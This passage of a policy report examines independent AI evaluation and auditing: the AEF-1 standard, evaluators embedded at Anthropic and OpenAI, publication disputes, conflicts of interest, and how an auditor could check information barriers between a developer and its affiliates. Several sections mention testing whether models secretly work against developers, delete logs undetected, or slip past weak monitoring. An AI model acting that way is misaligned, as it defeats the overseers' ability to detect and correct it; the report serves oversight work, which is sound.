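OpenAI's contract with Epoch allowed it access to the problems, so this was preferential allocation rather than a leak, and a barrier among Epoch's staff could not have prevented it. OpenAI could have limited the benefit with an internal barrier, giving the problems to a testing team and keeping them from the people who trained its models. Competitors would still have had to trust that this barrier worked, while OpenAI owned a test that people used to compare its models with those of its competitors.

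### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped develop the standard and has published how it applies the rules. The table lists the main conditions, drawing partly on the summary by Adan and colleagues.

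| Subject | AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended questioning of the model, ideally a view of its internals, with enough time and computing power | Asks for a near-final version and one without safeguards; reports what it received and whether that was enough |
| Payment | The evaluator should minimise conflicts of interest | Sometimes charges companies for the cost of testing; never accepts payment that depends on the results |
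| Disclosure | The evaluator should describe its methods and results openly, while protecting sensitive information | Publishes its funding, tests, settings and results; states whether any redactions affect its conclusions |
| Editorial control | The evaluator should control the scope, methods and presentation | Writes its own reports; developers may identify confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings |

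SecureBio also has rules that address the FrontierMath problem. It keeps some test questions entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. Developers receive summary scores, so they cannot tell which questions a model failed and train it to answer them. For the other private tests it runs for developers, SecureBio withholds solutions and scoring information. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help it find copies that have leaked onto the public internet.

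AEF-1 deals better with a developer that interferes in an evaluation than with one that does not hire the same evaluator again. Halden could let Marsh publish a harsh report in full and then hire someone else. Adan and colleagues observe that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be judged by the standard. Marsh therefore cannot secure that access by following the standard's rules.

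The rule on editorial control also depends on how broadly a developer defines confidential information. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, would be hard to reconcile with the rule. Readers who want to rely on the next report need to know whether the developer has such a right, even if it never uses it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

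OpenAI's first plan, which came ten days after Altman's promise, was vaguer than the promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partners and set no terms of access. It wrote that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

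OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI grants access according to each project's needs. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thought its work looked more like a contract job than an independent assessment.

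Working inside a company lets evaluators test things they cannot reach through an API. An outside tester can find out whether a model will try to delete a log file, for example, but not whether Halden's monitoring would catch it. Charnock and colleagues report that the first trial at Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring. The investigation at OpenAI that summer was less thorough because the evaluators had narrower access. They could not question the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

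The same access exposes more secrets, because an evaluator judging whether monitoring works may need to read records of what Halden's agents have been doing. That work could include improving Halden's training methods or preparing a product for launch.

Embedding evaluators in the developer's office can make each file safer, because they can read it on a supervised computer instead of receiving a copy. Charnock and colleagues count this as an advantage over remote testing. But embedded evaluators also see more than remote ones, and they still leave with whatever they remember.

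### The dispute over publication

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

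The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it does not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has removed a lot. Reuters' sources said both companies sought strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks had moved on by October 8, a week before it announced METR's access. Both accounts could be partly right if the terms changed during the negotiations.

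Much of the disagreement is hard to resolve because the facts that reveal a model's risks can also help a competitor. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether AI is speeding up a developer's research so much that people could lose control of it. The best evidence would include what the AI agents do, how well they do it and how much time they save, but another developer could use the same evidence to improve its own agents.

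This happened in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state which conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

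Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule reduces the risk of publishing a careless remark as fact. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something embarrassing, though OpenAI has less reason to do so because Apollo can report the refusal.

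Redaction can also widen the gap between affiliates and competitors. If Halden removes a passage about invoice reading from Marsh's public report, Crane cannot see it, but Halden can still show the full version to its sibling company Brook, which competes with Crane. An evaluation contract could prevent this by limiting Halden's affiliates to the public version until the model is released.

### Do evaluators serve the companies they test?

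Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic allows it. On this view, embedding METR might even be harmful, because it could create the appearance of oversight and reduce the pressure for a regulator. Kalkar and colleagues worry more broadly about capture, in which the people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve it. They warn that when evaluators routinely work on developers' terms, the purpose of evaluation narrows to what developers find useful.

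Defenders of these arrangements reply that few people know how to test a frontier model, and that many of them learned by working at or with the developers. If independence required having no ties at all, the remaining evaluators might miss the most important problems. Even a fully independent outsider cannot assess a company's internal monitoring without access.

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a limited test of both views. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated METR's employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. After its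 feedback, the reviewers made only minor changes and changed no conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed its conclusion without criticising the reasons for it.

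The review also supports the argument for access. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic who had read only the public report could not have found this out. However, the reviewers still relied on examples that Anthropic had selected and described, so the review cannot show what they would have found by looking for themselves.

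Other METR reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so the criticism did not end the relationship. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

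This record is good evidence against the simplest charge, that METR tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. A subtler bias could remain, because in October and November METR agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business, and nobody with the same access but no ties has repeated the work. Gyges's point about authority also remains unanswered, because METR can report that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate but cannot make Anthropic delay a model or collect better evidence.

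### Reducing the conflicts

#### Recusal

A person with a conflict of interest can withdraw from the work, which is called recusal. If one of Marsh's testers has a partner at Halden, Marsh can assign someone else. This works well for individual ties as long as staff report them and Marsh has enough other testers.

Recusal works badly when the whole organisation has the conflict. If Marsh gets most of its income from Halden, replacing one tester with another doesn't remove the conflict. Requiring organisations like METR to withdraw would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also mean fewer evaluations, and perhaps worse ones. A compromise would be to recuse people with close personal or financial ties, disclose the weaker ties, and have a second organisation with different ties check the most important findings.

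#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes an evaluator wait before taking certain jobs. If it covers jobs at Halden, the evaluator is less tempted to win one with a friendly report. It can also cover jobs at Halden's competitors or at Brook, which protects Halden's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect secrets.

How long a restriction should last depends on the information it protects. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a tester's knowledge of what a particular model can do would be largely out of date after a year, but knowledge of a new training method could stay valuable for longer.

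Long waits would also discourage people from becoming evaluators, since AI developers are among the most likely employers for anyone with these skills. Someone would have to pay people while they waited, and if Halden did, Marsh's staff would depend on Halden for income. California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Rules about assignments are more practical. Marsh could agree that any of its staff who work inside Halden won't be assigned to work inside another developer for six months afterwards, while leaving them free to resign and work anywhere.

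#### Pooled funding

Pooled funding separates the company that pays from the evaluator that receives the money. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers contribute to a shared AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the first contributors.

Suppose Marsh earns $10 million a year, including $6 million from Halden. A report that angers Halden puts 60% of that income at risk. If five developers instead pay $2 million each into a fund that hires Marsh, Halden cannot punish Marsh by cancelling a contract. This protection disappears if the contributors also decide which evaluators the fund hires. An industry body could help collect the money, but someone else should choose the evaluators.

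Even a well-run fund would not give Marsh access to Halden's models. METR's case shows that an evaluator can decline payment and still depend on the developer's permission. A contract or a law would have to require the developer to accept whichever evaluator the fund assigned. Illinois's audit law lets the developer choose its auditor.

#### Barriers inside evaluators

An evaluator can also build its own information barrier. METR (2026) describes one with six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information restricted to a single project. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on the evaluation can prompt the model or see its outputs, and they use a separate, secret copy of the analysis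 software.

METR's rules also cover indirect leaks. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because someone could work out by elimination which models METR can access. They should not put sensitive details in calendar entries, which may appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. METR also warns them against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses to learn from them.

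These measures resemble a bank's information barriers more closely than anything developers have published about keeping secrets from their affiliates. METR has also obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, not whether they worked over a longer period. No public study has examined leaks from evaluators as studies have for banks, so nobody outside METR knows how well its barrier has worked.

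Small evaluators have trouble assigning separate staff to competing developers because they have few experts. If Marsh has only one specialist in AI monitoring, that person may have to work on both Halden's systems and a competitor's. Marsh can still restrict files and use codenames, but the specialist will know about both projects. Accenture has enough people to staff projects separately, but its consultants have much more to gain from what the testers know. Its barrier would need to cover the executives responsible for both businesses, and Anthropic would need some way to check that it worked.

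## What an audit could verify

An auditor needs a rule to check a barrier against. A search in December 2026 found no policy from a leading AI developer explaining how it keeps unreleased models, or news about them, from other companies in its group. Such a rule could still exist in an internal manual, a private contract or a company filing.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and identified nine elements that many of them share. None of the nine concerns which companies get a model first or how a developer separates itself from its affiliates. The closest is the security of model weights, which eleven of the policies cover, but it is meant to prevent theft, not to limit the access a developer gives an affiliate. A rule that only one company had adopted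 would not appear among the common elements, so one may still exist.

Developers may prefer to settle these matters privately. When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, it wrote that it typically relies on custom contracts to make large partners follow its terms. If developers also use custom contracts with affiliates, an auditor would have to start with documents that outsiders never see.

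Suppose the developer Halden hires an independent evaluator, Marsh, to audit the barrier between Halden and its sibling company, Brook. Marsh has to find out whether the barrier could work, whether people respected it, and whether Brook still gained an advantage over its competitor, Crane. Marsh has to check all three because Halden might have excellent rules that everyone ignores, or a barrier that nobody breached but a contract that gave Brook the next model six weeks early.

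### Does a suitable barrier exist?

Marsh would start by listing the companies, people and model versions that the barrier should cover. The versions are easy to miss. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and overlooks a riskier one. A developer may have saved copies from different stages of training, internal research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Some customers keep custom weights in their own data centres. Marsh could therefore find perfect controls on Halden's next public model while Brook uses a preview version on other servers.

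Once the list is complete, Marsh can check Halden's rules for gaps. The rules should specify who approves access, when approval ends, which above-the-wall staff may know about both companies, and what happens when someone moves from Halden to Brook. Marsh should also test the technical limits for holes, for instance by using an ordinary Brook account to try to call the unreleased model or open its test results. If these attempts fail, Marsh knows only that the routes it tried were closed that day.

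Settings can change soon after an audit, a problem Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They suggest that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, do extra checks when it releases a model, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. For Halden, the weeks before each release matter most, because early access is most valuable then. An auditor who visited only once a year, in a quiet month, could miss every occasion when Brook stood to gain.

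### Did people respect the barrier?

#### Matching three lists

The best evidence of who used a model comes from comparing three records. Halden's compliance office keeps a register of people approved to use the unreleased model. The servers log the accounts that called it. Personnel records show who worked for Brook, or was on loan to it, and when. Because different departments keep these records, one person would find it hard to alter all three.

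Suppose the register contains 400 people and the log shows calls from 390 accounts. Marsh first matches each account to a person.

| Result of matching the register and the log | Number | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Approved people who used the model | 372 | Normal use, if the approval was still valid |
| People who used the model without approval | 12 | Late paperwork or a breach |
| Automated accounts with no named owner | 6 | Unknown users |
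| Approved people who never used the model | 28 | Unnecessary access that Halden can withdraw |

Marsh then compares the 384 named users with the personnel records and finds that eight were working for Brook when they used the model. Five had approval to test it for Brook, so these were recorded wall crossings. Two had no approval. The eighth had approval as a Halden engineer, moved to Brook in March and kept the old login until May. Marsh would miss this case if it checked the register for the engineer's name but didn't compare the dates.

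Marsh would need secondment agreements, lists of contractors and records of who could edit Brook's code, as well as payroll records, because a person on Halden's payroll may spend every working day at Brook. OpenAI's loan of engineers to DeployCo is a real example. Marsh would also have to trace which program sent each request from the six automated accounts and who controlled that program.

The log may be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting, which checks whether a company used its computing power as it said. If the servers running the model did enough work for about 10 million requests but the log contains only 9 million, Halden has to explain the difference. The method is technically difficult, and requests vary in how much computing they need, so Marsh should expect some mismatch and would not notice a few hundred secret requests from Brook.

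Matching accounts also fails to catch an approved Halden engineer who runs Brook's code through the model as a favour. To find this, Marsh has to read the requests themselves, or a random sample of them. If one request in 1,000 was work for Brook, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such request (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the rate was one in 100,000, Marsh would need a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance, and would probably have to use an AI model to screen it.

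Reading requests creates a new risk, because the log may contain the secrets of Crane and other customers who joined a preview. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem when they want to examine each other's confidential data. They often give the data to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions that the data could influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits. Marsh could have one team read the requests and report only whether any of them served Brook.

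#### Seeded details

An auditor cannot tell from a log who described the next model to a friend at Brook. Halden can sometimes trace such a leak by giving each group of insiders a slightly different version of a document. For example, its launch plan might call a minor feature "Heron" in the copy for the finance department, "Plover" in the one for the sales team and "Curlew" in the one for the parent company's executives. If a Brook planning document later mentions Heron, the information probably came from the finance department's copy.

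Halden can make many versions by varying several details at once. Five independent choices between two wordings produce 32 versions (2⁵), and ten produce 1,024, enough to give each of several hundred people a unique copy. But a single leaked paragraph may contain only two of the ten details, which would narrow the source to 256 of the 1,024 possible versions.

The details that differ between versions have to be trivial, because something like a false launch date could lead an honest team to make bad plans. Safety reports and information for investors should not contain even small invented facts. Marsh should keep the record of who received which version, so that nobody at Halden can use it to remove the identifying details or to frame a colleague by copying theirs.

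A match is strong evidence that information from a particular version reached Brook, but it does not show who passed it on, whether they meant to, or whether Brook used it. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because two insiders who compare their copies can remove the differences, and a remark that the next model is very good with invoices contains no seeded detail.

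Halden could also plant markers in the model's output, as OpenAI could have done to test Cursor. It could give each group a version of the model that prefers different names for temporary variables in code. If one version's preferred names turned up in Brook's software, they would point to the group whose access was used. This could catch the engineer who fixes Brook's code as a favour, unless someone rewrote the code first.

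#### Talk and executive decisions

Above-the-wall staff can help Brook without using the model. If the parent company's finance chief heard about the model in January and cancelled Brook's invoice scanner in February, the log would have no record of it. Seeded details would not expose it either if the finance chief never gave Brook a reason.

Marsh can list the people who knew about both companies and examine the decisions they made about Brook after learning of the model. Minutes and budget papers from the time are better evidence than explanations executives give a year later. Marsh can also interview staff separately and compare their accounts. It would still be hard to tell whether a finance chief cancelled the scanner for good commercial reasons or because of secret information, and the finance chief may not know which reason was decisive.

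Employees may notice things that aren't in the documents. Marsh could learn more from a Halden engineer who sat in a meeting where a manager briefed Brook than from any server log. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels, and even rewards, for whistleblowers. They also think an auditor should, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company such as Halden withholds records without giving a good reason.

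### Did affiliates gain anyway?

Marsh can measure an authorised head start from the log. If Brook first used the model on February 1 and Crane on March 15, Brook's head start was 42 days. This comparison needs no statistics and works whether or not anyone breached the barrier.

An advantage from leaked information is harder to measure. Tuch proposes using statistics to find leaks in banks, and Marsh could adapt this by comparing how soon companies launch products that use a new Halden model. If Halden's affiliates are regularly ready sooner than unrelated firms with similar products, they may have had advance information about the model.

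#### A worked example

Suppose that affiliates launch their products an average of 16 days after Halden releases a model, and unrelated firms an average of 30 days after. The affiliates have a 14-day lead. Launch times vary widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 20 days. If Marsh has data on 6 affiliate launches and 60 others, the standard error of the lead is

20 × √(1/6 + 1/60) ≈ 8.6 days

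As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with a true lead within two standard errors of the estimate. Here that range runs from −3 to 31 days, so the affiliates could have a month's lead or none. With 30 affiliate launches and 300 others, the standard error would fall to 3.8 days, and chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the lead.

| Affiliate launches | Other launches | Standard error | Plausible range for the true lead |
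|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 8.6 days | −3 to 31 days |
| 6 | 6,000 | 8.2 days | −2 to 30 days |
| 18 | 180 | 4.9 days | 4 to 24 days |
| 30 | 300 | 3.8 days | 6 to 22 days |

The second row shows that more data on unrelated firms barely helps, because the small number of affiliate launches causes most of the uncertainty. Marsh would need roughly 18 affiliate launches and 180 others to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 14-day lead.

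Few developers have enough affiliates to produce such numbers quickly. If Halden released four models a year and Brook launched one product with each, Marsh would wait seven and a half years for 30 launches. Ten affiliates would produce 30 launches in nine months, but those launches would use only three models, and something unusual about one model could affect all ten companies. Launches by the same company also tend to be alike, so 30 launches by three affiliates are weaker evidence than 30 by different companies. The formula assumes that launches are independent, so it would make Marsh too confident in both cases.

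#### Innocent reasons for a lead

Brook may lead unrelated firms simply because it works quickly. Marsh can check this by looking at products that Brook builds on other developers' models, about which it should have no inside information. If Brook's lead is 14 days with Halden's models and 10 days with other developers' models, only 4 days of the lead are specific to Halden. Economists used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study banks.

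The extra comparison adds uncertainty. If each lead has a standard error of 3.8 days, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.4 days (√(3.8² + 3.8²)), so chance could easily explain a 4-day difference. A 13-day difference would be much more suspicious. But Brook's engineers use Halden's software every day and might know it especially well, which would speed up their work only with Halden's models.

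An affiliate may also have had permission to start early because it helped build the model, as Cursor did with Grok 4.5. Governments can give companies a head start too. If one of the approved partners in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview had launched a product early, the launch would look suspicious in data like Marsh's even without a leak.

Marsh should therefore exclude launches by companies with recorded early access before it looks for signs of a leak. If the remaining affiliates still have a lead, Marsh can check whether they were ready on release day for abilities Halden had never mentioned in public, much as the German bank study focused on unscheduled news. That would be more suspicious than being ready for a feature Halden had advertised for months.

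An audit that found no lead in Brook's launch dates would not rule out misuse, because Brook could have used secret information to build a better product or cancel one that was going to fail, without launching anything sooner.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. They range from the lowest level, where auditors mostly have to accept what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors should be able to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. The levels cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They don't cover favouritism towards affiliates, so the table's last column applies them to Halden and Brook by analogy.

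| Level | Time and access | What could still go unnoticed | What Marsh could learn about Brook |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Whether Halden has suitable written rules |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Whether a sample of approvals, logs and personnel records agree |
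| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and continuous access to relevant internal messages | Extremely sophisticated deception | Whether executives' messages and decisions respect the barrier |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Whether Halden is secretly running a copy of the model for Brook |

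Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if developers and others invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

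AAL-2 would suit most of the checks on Halden if Marsh could also see the logs of who used the model. The log samples that AAL-2 gives auditors come from training and testing. Checking executives properly would take something closer to AAL-3, because the evidence is in their messages and meetings. AAL-4 would add little. Its hardware checks can reveal a hidden copy of a model, but Brook has easier ways to benefit than running one in a secret data centre, and the checks would not reveal a conversation between two executives.

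The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but their task is to examine safety. Having them check the information barrier too would probably cost much less than hiring a separate auditor. However, Halden would have to agree, and the evaluators would have less time for safety.

### Who should do the audit?

The United States has detailed independence rules for auditors of public companies. Congress strengthened these rules in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

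Under these rules and those of the SEC, an auditor may not own shares in a client or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also may not keep the client's books or do certain other work for it, because it might then have to check its own work. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years. Members of the audit team generally must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client.

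The SEC's rules also generally treat a client's important affiliates as part of the client. This would matter for Marsh because owning shares in Brook, or earning large consulting fees from it, would give Marsh a reason to overlook Halden's favours to Brook even if Marsh had no other tie to Halden.

Brundage and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI audits, but with some flexibility because few people have the necessary skills and many of them own shares in AI companies. A lead auditor should not directly hold shares in the company under audit. Other team members could hold some if they disclosed them. A recent employee of the company might do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

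Limits on income from a single client are harder to copy. In other fields, they are typically 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If a firm's clients all paid the same fees, it would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

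These rules still let companies choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they check. They also wanted an AI equivalent of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

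### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits. California passed a separate law in September 2026 that has the state approve qualified evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues note that developers do not have to use them.

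From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of very large models to hire an auditor every year if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make it work on site and forbid it to copy anything. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, report its own conflicts of interest and sign the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

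The audit covers a developer's compliance with the law's provisions on catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An unfair advantage in accounting software is not such a risk, and the law does not require the audit to examine whether affiliates get models early. The law defines an affiliate much as a bank regulator would, but uses the term only to add up revenue.

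The closest provision requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". An auditor could therefore look into a Halden engineer who copied the weights to Brook's servers without permission. But a copy approved by Halden's management would be an authorised transfer, and if Brook used the model through an API, the weights would never leave Halden.

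The law's definition of deployment might affect early access indirectly. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. Deployment includes making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate it. Early commercial use by Crane would seem to count, so Halden would have to publish the report by then. It is less clear whether Brook's use would count, because the law does not say whether an affiliate is a third party. If it is, Halden could still give Brook a head start, but could not keep the model secret from the public while Brook used it to build products.

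Halden could also bring the barrier within the audit voluntarily. The law requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Halden's framework limited affiliates' access, perhaps to prevent theft or misuse, the auditor would have to check whether Halden followed those limits. Breaking them could bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation, which gives Halden a reason to leave them out. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so Crane could not sue under the Act.

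The Act's independence rule forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not mention the developer's affiliates. Marsh could apparently own part of Brook and still audit Halden, though Marsh would still have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

From 2027, large developers must also tell the state who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while one with a publicly traded owner must list only holders of 50% or more. These lists could help an auditor identify companies that share an owner with the developer, although they include only the owners, not their other companies.

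A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would also require licensed evaluators to check every six months that large developers are reducing catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar and colleagues. To cover affiliates, a law would have to make developers record who used each unreleased model and when, and make the auditor compare affiliates' access with their competitors' access.

### Which checks to do first

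The table ranks the checks by how much they would probably reveal for their cost. Comparing access dates comes first because it is cheap and can expose a head start that Halden granted openly, which a search for leaks would miss. Comparing product launches comes last because most developers have too few affiliates to give a clear result.

| Rank | Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
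|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the contracts and first-use dates of affiliates and their competitors | How long a recorded head start lasted, and whether Halden authorised it | That Brook received no secret information or unrecorded help |
| 2 | Match approvals, usage logs and personnel records | That particular people used the model without valid approval | That approved users did no work for Brook, or that nobody talked |
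| 3 | Read the rules and test them from an ordinary Brook account | That the barrier has a particular gap | That people respect the rules, or that no other gap exists |
| 4 | Read a random sample of requests to the model | That someone used the model for Brook's work | That rare misuse did not occur |
| 5 | Interview above-the-wall staff and review their decisions about Brook | That an executive knew a secret before making a decision | That the secret caused the decision, unless someone admits it or wrote it down |
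| 6 | Seed documents with distinct details | That information from a particular version reached Brook | Who leaked it, or that no leak occurred if nothing turns up |
| 7 | Compare the launch timing of affiliates and unrelated firms | That affiliates are ready sooner than chance would explain | Whether a leak, a contract or skill caused the lead |
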